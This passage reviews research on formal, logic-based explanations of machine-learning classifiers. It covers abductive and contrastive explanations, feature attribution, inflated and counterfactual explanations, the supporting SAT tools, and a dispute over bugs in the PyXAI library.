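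Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract them from the training data. Their program removes the class column, treats one of the remaining features as if it were the class, and uses MaxSAT to list minimal if-then rules that predict its value without exception. It then does the same for the other features. One rule from a sample of census data is that anyone whose relationship is "husband" has the status "married". If φ(x) means that x obeys all the rules, the condition for a weak AXp becomes

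∀x. (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X and φ(x)) → κ(x) = c

Suppose a decision list predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for any other man who is not a husband, and a high income for everyone else. It predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". The AXp is {status, relationship, sex}. It includes status because the list would predict a high income for a married man "not in family". Now suppose the data support the rule that every man "not in family" is separated. Under this rule, no man "not in family" can be married, so the AXp shrinks to {relationship, sex}. For the same reason, {status} is no longer a CXp.

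Yu and colleagues prove that every ordinary AXp contains an AXp that is valid under the rules, and that every CXp under the rules contains an ordinary CXp. Background knowledge therefore tends to shorten AXps and lengthen CXps. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for boosted trees.

| Data set | AXp without rules | AXp with rules | CXp without rules | CXp with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
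| Adult (income) | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 3.91 | 3.09 | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Lending | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism | 6.04 | 4.04 | 1.17 | 1.67 |

For binarized neural networks, the average AXp on the income data fell from 7.51 features to 3.00.

But the guarantee now depends on the rules. They were about 99% accurate on data the program had not seen, but each data set had nearly 2,000 of them, so a genuine new input could easily break one. Yu and colleagues partly remedy this with a procedure that discards rules one at a time and reports a minimal set that the explanation needs. The guarantee holds for every input that obeys the rules in that set, and a user can read them and reject any that look accidental.

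They also repeated the audit of heuristic explainers with the rules applied. On boosted trees, the share of correct explanations rose from 38% to 61% for LIME, from 73% to 94% for SHAP and from 14% to 73% for Anchor. More than two-thirds of Anchor's failures therefore depended on inputs that the rules exclude. The earlier failure rates are a much weaker guide to how these tools perform on realistic inputs than they appear to be.

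### Counting explanations to rank features

One prediction can have thousands of AXps, with nothing to tell the user which to read. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, use all of them to score the features. The formal feature attribution (FFA) of a feature is the share of AXps that contain it:

FFA(i) = (number of AXps that contain i) / (number of AXps)

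Suppose that a loan decision has three AXps: {income, debt}, {income, age} and {debt, age, job}.

| Feature | AXps that contain it | FFA | Weighted FFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Debt | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Age | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Job | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The weighted version is a response to the objection that a feature matters more in a short explanation than in a long one. Each AXp contributes 1 divided by its size, which in this example puts income ahead of debt and age. In the experiments, the two versions gave almost identical results after rescaling.

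Exact FFA requires every AXp, and there may be too many to list. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate it from the AXps found so far, and the user can stop the search at any time. Their program collects AXps by searching for CXps. Every CXp overlaps every AXp, so the program picks a minimal set of features that overlaps all the AXps found so far, and the oracle checks whether changing those features can alter the prediction. If so, the set is a CXp. If not, the remaining features guarantee the prediction, and the program reduces them to a new AXp.

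In the loan example, the program has no AXps at first, so it proposes the empty set. That fails and might yield the AXp {income, debt}. The proposal {income} then fails because debt, age and job stay fixed, which yields {debt, age, job}. The proposal {debt} fails too and yields {income, age}. The program has now found all three AXps but none of the four CXps.

On larger problems, the search finds fewer and fewer new AXps as it goes on. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, presented at the SAT conference in 2024, have the program switch to a direct search for AXps when this happens. They also show that computing FFA is #P-hard even when the program already has every CXp, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems. This holds even if every CXp contains just two features, because the CXps are then the edges of a graph,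 the AXps are the minimal sets of points that touch every edge, and counting those sets is known to be hard.

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey compared formal feature attribution (FFA) with LIME and SHAP on 11 tabular data sets. Average rank correlations with FFA, on a scale from −1 to 1, ranged from −0.39 to 0.27. On images of 10 by 10 pixels, ten seconds of search gave an estimate closer to exact FFA than LIME or SHAP did. For a model that distinguishes 1 from 3, the estimate's total error over the 100 pixels was 5.74, compared with 10.07 for SHAP and 11.50 for LIME. After 20 minutes of search, the estimate's error fell to 2.67. LIME and SHAP each took less than a second.

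The comparison takes FFA as the standard, so it cannot show that FFA is the better measure of importance. A small census model in the same paper provides stronger evidence. Its prediction has two AXps, {education, hours} and {education, status}, so education has an FFA of 1. LIME and SHAP both gave weight to the relationship feature, which is irrelevant to the prediction, and neither ranked education first. However, FFA does not shorten explanations. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that the set of features with a nonzero FFA is in practice much larger than a single AXp.

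Yu and colleagues also applied FFA to just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates whether a code change will introduce a bug, so that developers can check the riskiest changes first. The models were logistic regressions, which are monotonic, so computing exact FFA took less than a second per prediction. On 500 changes from each of two open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation with FFA (−0.13 to 0.05). Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey returned to the problem with Fu and Tantithamthavorn in *A Formal Explainer for Just-In-Time Defect Predictions*, published in a software engineering journal in 2024.

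### From exact values to intervals

An AXp for the iris flower guarantees setosa for a petal length of exactly 1.4, but doesn't cover a length of 1.5. An inflated explanation widens each fixed value to an interval or set that still guarantees the prediction. Izza, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva introduced the idea in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, presented at AAAI in 2024. In the iris model, 1.4 can be widened to any petal length below 2.45. At 2.45, setosa's score drops to −0.415, below versicolor's.

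With two or more features, widening one interval can limit how far another can be widened. Suppose a model approves an application when two scores, each between 0 and 10, add up to at least 10, and an applicant has 8 and 7. Widening the first score as far as possible gives "at least 3 and at least 7", which covers 21% of all possible inputs. Starting with the second gives "at least 8 and at least 2", which covers 16%. The explanation "at least 5 and at least 5" covers 25%, the largest possible share, but widening one score fully before the other cannot produce it.

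Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues look for this broadest explanation in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (IJCAI 2025). One co-author is Sasha Rubin, whose earlier work on constraints Yu had built on. Trees suit the task because their thresholds leave only a finite number of intervals to consider.

### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

When an applicant is rejected, a CXp guarantees only that some change to the features it lists would reverse the decision. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev and colleagues extend this guarantee to a whole region of inputs.

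They start from the account of "what if" statements by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in every situation that is closest to the actual one among those where A is true. Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini applied the idea to classifiers in 2023, measuring closeness by the number of changed features. A full explanation of this kind lists every closest input that is classified differently. The list can be exponentially long, or infinite if a feature is continuous.

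Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose a more limited statement, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation, or CFXp. It consists of a minimal set γ of features to change, a witness y that supplies their new values, and a support δ of features that must keep their old ones. Together they guarantee the new class q:

∀x. (xᵢ = yᵢ for every i ∈ γ and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ δ) → κ(x) = q

In the three-feature example, the input (1, 0, 0) belongs to class 0. Changing x₂ to 1 while x₁ stays at 1 guarantees class 1, whatever x₃ is. Here γ is {2}, the witness is (1, 1, 0) and δ is {1}. The other CFXp changes x₃ to 1 and has an empty support, since x₁ and x₂ then no longer affect the class.

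The construction uses the group's existing tools. A program computes a CXp, keeps the witness the oracle found, and then computes an AXp for that witness. In the example, the CXp is {2} and the witness is (1, 1, 0). Releasing x₁ allows (0, 1, 0), which belongs to class 0, so the program fixes x₁ again. Releasing x₃ cannot change the class. The AXp is therefore {1, 2}, and subtracting the CXp leaves the support {1}.

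The program never needs to release the features in the CXp. If undoing one of the changes left the witness in the same class, a smaller set of changes would have been enough, and the CXp would not have been minimal. The same reasoning shows that CFXps and CXps always consist of the same sets of changed features, so a CFXp adds only how far each reversal of the decision extends.

The experiments cover 3,755 predictions on the 21 data sets from the MaxSAT study. On boosted trees, computing a CFXp took a mean of 2.098 seconds and a median of 0.5, and every run finished. Listing all the closest inputs reached the five-minute limit in 428 cases. The completed lists had a median of 19 inputs and a maximum of 17,697.

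Ignatiev and colleagues also compared CFXps with DiCE, Growing Spheres and a method by Sandra Wachter and others, which each return a single altered input. The fourth column gives the share of cases in which the CFXp changed no more features than the other tool did.

| Model | Method | Mean features changed | CFXp changed no more | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | CFXp | 1.97 | – | 2.10 |
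| Boosted trees | DiCE | 2.31 | 87.2% | 0.48 |
| Boosted trees | Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 95.3% | 5.52 |
| Boosted trees | Wachter | 20.59 | 100% | 41.13 |
| Neural networks | CFXp | 2.06 | – | 0.31 |
| Neural networks | DiCE | 2.08 | 79.9% | 0.41 |
| Neural networks | Growing Spheres | 9.84 | 97.2% | 27.55 |
| Neural networks | Wachter | 20.12 | 99.7% | 4.16 |

The most serious competitor is DiCE, which was more than four times as fast on boosted trees and changed almost as few features. Wachter's method does badly partly because it minimises the total size of the changes rather than their number, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out.

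A user could also compute an AXp for DiCE's altered input. On boosted trees this took 1.80 seconds on average and left 57.3% of the features free to vary, compared with 58.3% for a CFXp. Ignatiev and colleagues object that in 22.6% of cases the AXp omitted at least one of the changes DiCE had suggested. But the user can skip any omitted change, because the AXp guarantees the new class without it. Dropping those changes would give a similar regional guarantee, though not always with a minimal set of changes.

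The guarantees were much narrower for the neural networks, which had hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and only 273 to 1,121 trainable parameters. On average, 17.4% of the features could vary, and 21.8% of the CFXps covered nothing beyond the witness. Choosing a witness further from the boundary between classes raised the first figure to 22.2% and lowered the second to 11.8%.

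## How the terms and tools spread, and where other groups disagree

Many of the group's explainers depend on PySAT, a toolkit that Ignatiev, Antonio Morgado and Marques-Silva published in 2018. It lets Python programs call SAT solvers. A researcher can load an encoded model into a solver once and then run many queries, changing only the list of fixed features each time. The solver reuses what it derived in earlier queries, which saves time because releasing features one by one produces a long series of similar queries.

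RC2, Ignatiev's MaxSAT solver, is part of the toolkit. It first runs a SAT solver to try to satisfy every weighted constraint. If that is impossible, the SAT solver returns a core, a group of constraints that cannot all hold. RC2 adds the smallest weight in the core to a running total, relaxes the core so that one of its constraints may fail, and tries again. For example, if two constraints with weights 3 and 2 contradict each other, the first core contains both, the total rises to 2, and the second attempt leaves the constraint with weight 2 unsatisfied. The first successful attempt gives an optimal solution.

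*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) describes two public explainers that use these tools. XReason, built on RC2, handles boosted trees and random forests whose trees cast weighted votes. RFxpl uses plain SAT for forests in which each tree has one vote. The same encoding can also test a forest for bias by searching for two people who differ only in protected attributes such as race or gender but receive different predictions.

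There is more evidence that other groups cite the papers than that they run this software. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) cites one clear case of use, an extension of XReason that detects adversarial examples with formal explanations.

### Tutorials, position papers and talks

Members of the group taught tutorials at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences in 2020 and 2021, and a course at a European summer school in 2023. Marques-Silva wrote roughly 80 pages of lecture notes for the Reasoning Web summer school in 2022. The group's later papers cite these notes for basic definitions.

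Two position papers argued for logic-based explanation to a wider audience. In his 2020 overview, Ignatiev called it indispensable for anyone who wants explanations they can trust. His 2022 paper with Marques-Silva grouped this work with that of Darwiche's team under the name "formal XAI". The case for logic-based explanation is persuasive where a user needs a guarantee, since sampling can miss counterexamples. But a bug in the program that produces a proof can make the proof wrong, and Ignatiev's group later found errors in another team's formal explainer.

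In July 2026, Marques-Silva gave four invited presentations at the Federated Logic Conference: a summer school lecture on 13 July and talks at SAT on 21 July, at KR on 23 July and at a workshop on 25 July. The invitations show the work's standing among logic researchers, but are little evidence of its reach in machine learning. The SAT talk is especially weak evidence of outside interest, because Ignatiev co-edited that conference's proceedings. In his KR slides, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Marques-Silva notes that the four papers he criticises, which introduced LIME, SHAP and Anchor and argued for interpretable models, have more than 120,000 citations.

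### Several names for one explanation

In 2018, Shih, Choi and Darwiche called their explanations PI-explanations, where PI stands for prime implicant. A prime implicant is a set of conditions that guarantees a Boolean formula is true, but no longer does so if any condition is dropped. Darwiche and Auguste Hirth later used the name "sufficient reason". In *Trustable Explainable AI* (2026), the paper for the SAT talk, Marques-Silva accepts that AXps and PI-explanations have equivalent definitions and adds that "abductive explanation" is now the more widely used term.

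Current papers use both vocabularies. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), an engineering survey, uses the term "AXp" and gives the other names as synonyms. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses the terms "sufficient reasons" and "necessary reasons".

The choice of vocabulary can cause errors with contrastive explanations. Darwiche's group relates these explanations to prime implicates. An implicate is an either-or condition that every input in a class meets, and it is prime if no shorter part of it is also an implicate. In the three-feature example, the two prime implicates of class 0 are "x₃ = 0" and "x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 0". The CXps of the input (1, 0, 0) are {2} and {3}, but "x₂ = 0" is not an implicate, because (0, 1, 0) also belongs to class 0.

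The match appears only after a program has reduced the model to the conditions that explain this input, here x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Marques-Silva draws this distinction, but Izza and colleagues equate a CXp with a prime implicate of the function that defines the class.

Researchers have made progress in compiling complex models into such a form. One of the algorithms in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests* compiled forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of 19 data sets.

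Marques-Silva seems tired of the argument over names. On a slide from the KR talk, he lists the names and asks whether researchers should "stop splitting hairs" and try to have an impact on machine learning.

### Whether an AXp is abduction

Létoffé and colleagues also report an "emergent controversy" over whether abductive explanations (AXps) count as abduction in the logical sense, and cite Faezeh Labbaf and colleagues' *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025). They respond in an appendix to their April 2026 survey, and Marques-Silva repeats the argument in the SAT paper.

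The answer uses a 1995 definition by Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob. An abduction problem has a background theory R, a set of hypotheses and an observation M. A solution is a set S of hypotheses that meets two conditions:

1. R and S are consistent with each other.
2. R and S together imply M.

To apply this to a prediction, let R encode the model, each hypothesis be the statement that one feature has its observed value, and M be the statement that the model predicts class c. The first condition always holds, because the input satisfies R and every hypothesis. The second holds exactly when S is a weak AXp. The subset-minimal solutions are therefore the AXps.

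This proof settles the formal question. But in a typical use of abduction, such as medical diagnosis, the hypotheses may be false, and the consistency test rules some out. With an AXp, every hypothesis is already known to be true, so the test never excludes any. A critic could accept the proof and still think the name suggests a search for unknown causes.

### What other groups took and changed

Labbaf and colleagues also offer an alternative to fixed feature values. Their space explanation is a formula that describes a region of inputs with the same prediction. The method starts with one such formula, which cannot hold if the network predicts another class. Craig interpolation then uses the proof of that contradiction to derive a weaker formula, which covers a larger region and still rules out the other classes. An earlier version of the work, *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*,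 introduces a tool for this called SpEXplAIn.

Formulas improve on inflated explanations because they can relate features to each other. In the earlier example, the model approves an application when two scores between 0 and 10 add up to at least 10. The best explanation with a separate interval for each score covers 25% of inputs. The formula "the scores add up to at least 10" covers 50%, which is every approved input. But such formulas may be harder to read, and removing all redundancy from them can take considerable extra time.

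The original method most needs outside help with neural networks. Marques-Silva writes that ordinary AXps for neural networks have not observably improved since the first experiments in 2019. One response is to guarantee the prediction only near the input, as Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett did in their 2023 system VeriX. The group's own distance-restricted explanations do the same.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* applies logic-based explanation to a model's confidence as well as its predicted class. It cites work that applies such explanations to boosted-tree forecasts of imbalance prices.

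Other papers are better evidence that the group's work is cited than that it is used. *ExplAIner* (2026) proposes a declarative query language, in which users specify the explanation they want and the system finds it. It cites at least six papers by members of the group, and work by their French competitors. The engineering survey recommends AXps for aerospace and structural applications that require formal certification, and repeats the warning about redundant paths in decision trees. But it also states that exact polynomial-time methods exist for decision lists, which Marques-Silva's KR slides class as computationally hard.

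Ideas also spread through joint work. Huang has written with Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz, who led the development of the neural network verifiers Reluplex and Marabou. In 2023, Cooper and Leila Amgoud studied AXps that are guaranteed only over a sample of inputs, so they can be checked quickly without access to the model. Marques-Silva and Huang later used this kind of check in nuSHAP, their alternative to SHAP. Sasha Rubin also wrote a 2025 paper with the Monash researchers.

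### The PyXAI dispute

PyXAI is a Python library from the CRIL laboratory in Lens, France. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe it as a tool for explaining and correcting decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. The PyXAI website credits Marques-Silva, Huang and Ignatiev with exposing misconceptions about SHAP and LIME. The explainers from Ignatiev's group, in turn, use Glucose, a SAT solver that Gilles Audemard co-wrote.

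In November 2025, Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers*, which reported incorrect explanations from PyXAI on most of the data sets they tested. An abductive explanation failed their checks if its features did not guarantee the prediction or if any of those features was unnecessary. They applied the corresponding checks to contrastive explanations.

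PyXAI's developers replied on a web page, *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, and admitted one bug. When the trees of a two-class random forest split their votes equally, PyXAI broke the tie incorrectly, which made some of its explanations false. The developers described such cases as infrequent and corrected the error. PyXAI's *Release Notes* for version 1.1.1 cite the group's paper.

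They attributed the many other discrepancies to different definitions. An AXp fixes features at their exact values, whereas PyXAI's explanations consist of conditions that the trees test, such as "over 5". In their example, a model approves a medication for patients over 5 who are either no older than 30 or unvaccinated, so it approves a patient who is 25 and unvaccinated.

| Question | Ignatiev's group | PyXAI |
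|---|---|---|
| Why did the model approve? | Age is 25 | Over 5 and no older than 30; or over 5 and unvaccinated |
| What could change the decision? | A different age | An age of 5 or less; or an age over 30 together with vaccination |

Under the group's test, "over 5 and unvaccinated" is redundant because it uses two features when age alone is enough. But neither condition can be dropped, because without "over 5" the explanation would cover an unvaccinated three-year-old, and without "unvaccinated" it would cover a vaccinated 40-year-old, both of whom the model rejects.

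The developers argue that their version is more useful. A doctor who knows that children should not take the medication would see nothing wrong with "age is 25", but "over 5" shows that the model would approve it for a six-year-old. The group's contrastive explanation does not specify which ages would change the decision, and changing the age to 26, for example, would not.

The group's newer methods address only part of this. An inflated explanation widens "age is 25" to "over 5 and no older than 30", which is PyXAI's first explanation. It cannot produce the second, because the AXp does not include vaccination. Yet if ages are evenly spread from 0 to 100 and half of patients are vaccinated, regardless of age, the second explanation covers 47.5% of patients and the first only 25%. Ignatiev and his co-authors sought the broadest explanation in their 2025 paper, and by that standard the second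 explanation is better, even though it fails their test. Their counterfactual explanations would add a specific new age, but it would have to be 5 or less. They would never include waiting until after 30 and getting vaccinated, because changing age alone can already reverse the decision.

The difference in definitions does not account for false abductive explanations, however. If a set of conditions guarantees the prediction, then fixing the features at values that meet those conditions also guarantees it. So an explanation whose features fail the group's first check is also wrong by PyXAI's definition, as long as both sides consider the same possible inputs. The developers' argument about redundancy is stronger, but they support it with examples and do not report how many of the failures disappear under their own definition.

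They also reply that two of the false contrastive explanations in the paper do not occur when PyXAI uses its domain theory. The domain theory is a set of logical links between conditions, such as the fact that anyone over 30 is also over 5. Without it, the solver can consider an impossible patient who is over 30 but not over 5. An abductive explanation remains correct, though it may be longer than necessary, because a guarantee that covers impossible patients also covers real ones. But a contrastive explanation needs only one input with a different prediction, and that input may be impossible, so a user who leaves the domain theory off can get false contrastive explanations.

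PyXAI now requires a domain theory for at least one newer feature. Its June 2026 notebook *Coverage Reasons* describes abductive explanations that are as general as possible. The program stops with an error if the user has not supplied the information that the domain theory needs. For one credit application, the explanation contained 473 conditions, which PyXAI condensed into nine statements about features.

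Version 2.0.0 of PyXAI also fixed wrong predictions and explanations for models from recent versions of XGBoost, a program that trains boosted trees. PyXAI had mishandled the starting score that XGBoost adds to the trees' scores. The error supports the group's point that formal explainers need testing, since exact reasoning about an incorrectly imported model still gives wrong answers.

The group has continued to cite its findings. In March 2026, Izza and colleagues excluded PyXAI from their experiments because it may give "incorrect or redundant explanations" and does not support forests with weighted votes. The charge of redundancy depends on the group's own definition, but the lack of weighted-vote support is a sound reason to leave PyXAI out of that part of the comparison. Marques-Silva's July SAT paper cites the bugs again but does not discuss the difference in definitions.
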